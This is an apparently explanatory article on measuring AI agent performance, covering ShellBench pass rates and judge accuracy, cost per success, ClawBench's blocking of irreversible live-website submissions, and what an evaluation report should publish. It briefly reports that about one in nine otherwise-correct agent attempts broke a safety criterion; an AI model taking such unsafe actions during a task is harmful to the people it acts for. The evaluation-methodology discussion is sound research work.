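For *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (2026), Koc and colleagues tested 19 models in up to five scaffolds, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts per task. Of the 84,600 attempts, 42.9% passed. At least one attempt passed in 59.9% of the groups of three, and all three passed in 26.5%. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a pass@1 of 62.5%, pass@3 of 75.1% and pass^3 of 48.8%. Koc and colleagues point out that the judge graded each run only once, so some of the variation between attempts may come from the judge.

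The safety criteria lowered the pass rate, which would have been 48.3% if only correctness had counted. About one in nine attempts that got everything else right broke a safety criterion. That share may be too high, because human annotators checked 17 of the safety failures the judge reported and agreed with only ten.

The annotators checked 278 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 89.9%. They overturned 16 of its 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes. The median task has 7.5 criteria, and one wrong fail is enough to fail a successful run, so the benchmark's scores could be noticeably too low. Wrong passes have less effect, because a bad run often fails another criterion. Nobody graded whole runs by hand, so a and b for complete tasks remain unknown.

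ShellBench also shows how much a score can depend on one requirement. In a task about choosing a restaurant for a group, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right one, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name all the files that supported the choice. Naming them was part of the request, so the verdicts are fair, but many people wouldn't have noticed the omission. Anyone who reads that agents passed this task 26% of the time should also know that most of the failures came from this omission alone.

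### Cost, irreversible actions and unclear standards

Repeated runs are expensive. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost an estimated $1.10 per attempt, or about $5,000 for its 4,500 attempts, excluding the cost of the judge. Fable 5's budget on the Remote Labor Index allowed up to $36,000 for 240 projects, excluding pay for the human reviewers. On a limited budget, it is usually better to add tasks before adding attempts, unless repeatability is the main question.

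The comparison should also include the agent's running costs. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of its ShellBench attempts at $0.19 each, or about $0.31 per success, compared with $1.76 per success for GPT-6 Astra. These figures exclude the cost of finding and repairing failures, which may be much greater than the token cost.

Some actions are hard to test because nobody can undo them. ClawBench runs agents on live websites, where they place orders, book appointments and apply for jobs. According to Steel.dev, its software blocks the final submission, so the agent doesn't buy anything. NAIL Group's *ClawBench Leaderboard* explains that the grader first checks whether the blocked request would have gone to the right address, and a model judge then checks its contents. In a result listed on TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* page, one agent sent the right type of request in 48.46% of 130 runs, but the contents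 were also correct in only 18.46% of the runs. Blocking the submission also means the evaluator never finds out whether the website would have accepted it.

Other outcomes take too long to appear. Evaluators can use an adjustable clock to test whether a reset link expires, but not whether fewer members phone the office or whether the next developer can maintain the code. The club would have to follow the feature for months after release, and by then a newer model would probably have replaced the agent.

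Work without an agreed standard, such as a research plan or a new design for the club's website, is the hardest to measure. An evaluator can leave such tasks out, but then the score applies only to work with checkable answers. METR reported in November 2026 that public models can succeed about half the time on checkable tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. It also found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, and warned that the models' abilities are getting harder to measure. For hard-to-score tasks, several experts can compare the agent's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. If the experts often disagree, the evaluator should publish the disagreement along with the average, because a precise percentage alone would suggest an agreed standard that doesn't exist.

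### What to publish with the score

Readers can interpret a success rate only if they know how the evaluator produced it. A published result should include:

- the request the agent received, the starting state and the exact rule for a pass
- the model, the scaffold and its version, the reasoning effort, and the limits on time and money
- the number of tasks and attempts, with an uncertainty range that allows for differences between tasks
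- pass@1, plus pass^k if people will rely on the agent repeatedly
- the number of crashed, repeated or missing runs, and how the evaluator counted them
- the results of the grader tests and the hand check, with both the raw score and the corrected one
- harmful failures, counted separately from harmless ones
- the cost per attempt

The scaffold and effort setting can affect the score as much as the model does. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of its ShellBench attempts at the lowest effort and 66.4% at the highest. Among the five best models, a single model's scores typically spanned 9.6 points across scaffolds, while the different models' scores within one scaffold typically spanned 7.9 points.

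Missing runs can also change a headline figure. Early reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index, but this covered only 218 of the 240 projects because, as 新智元 explains, US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. If Fable 5 had failed all the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. ShellBench's published data don't distinguish retries or infrastructure errors from ordinary runs. Its archived records reproduce the scores for 79 of the 94 combinations of model and scaffold, but the other 15 require a final list of accepted runs that isn't in the published data.

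The tennis club's evaluator could report that the agent passed 70% of 1,000 attempts at 50 tasks, and that its true success rate is about 55%, plus or minus six points, based on a hand check of 200 attempts. That margin covers only the uncertainty from the hand check. The uncertainty about how the agent would do on the club's next request is considerably larger, because the evaluation included only 50 tasks.
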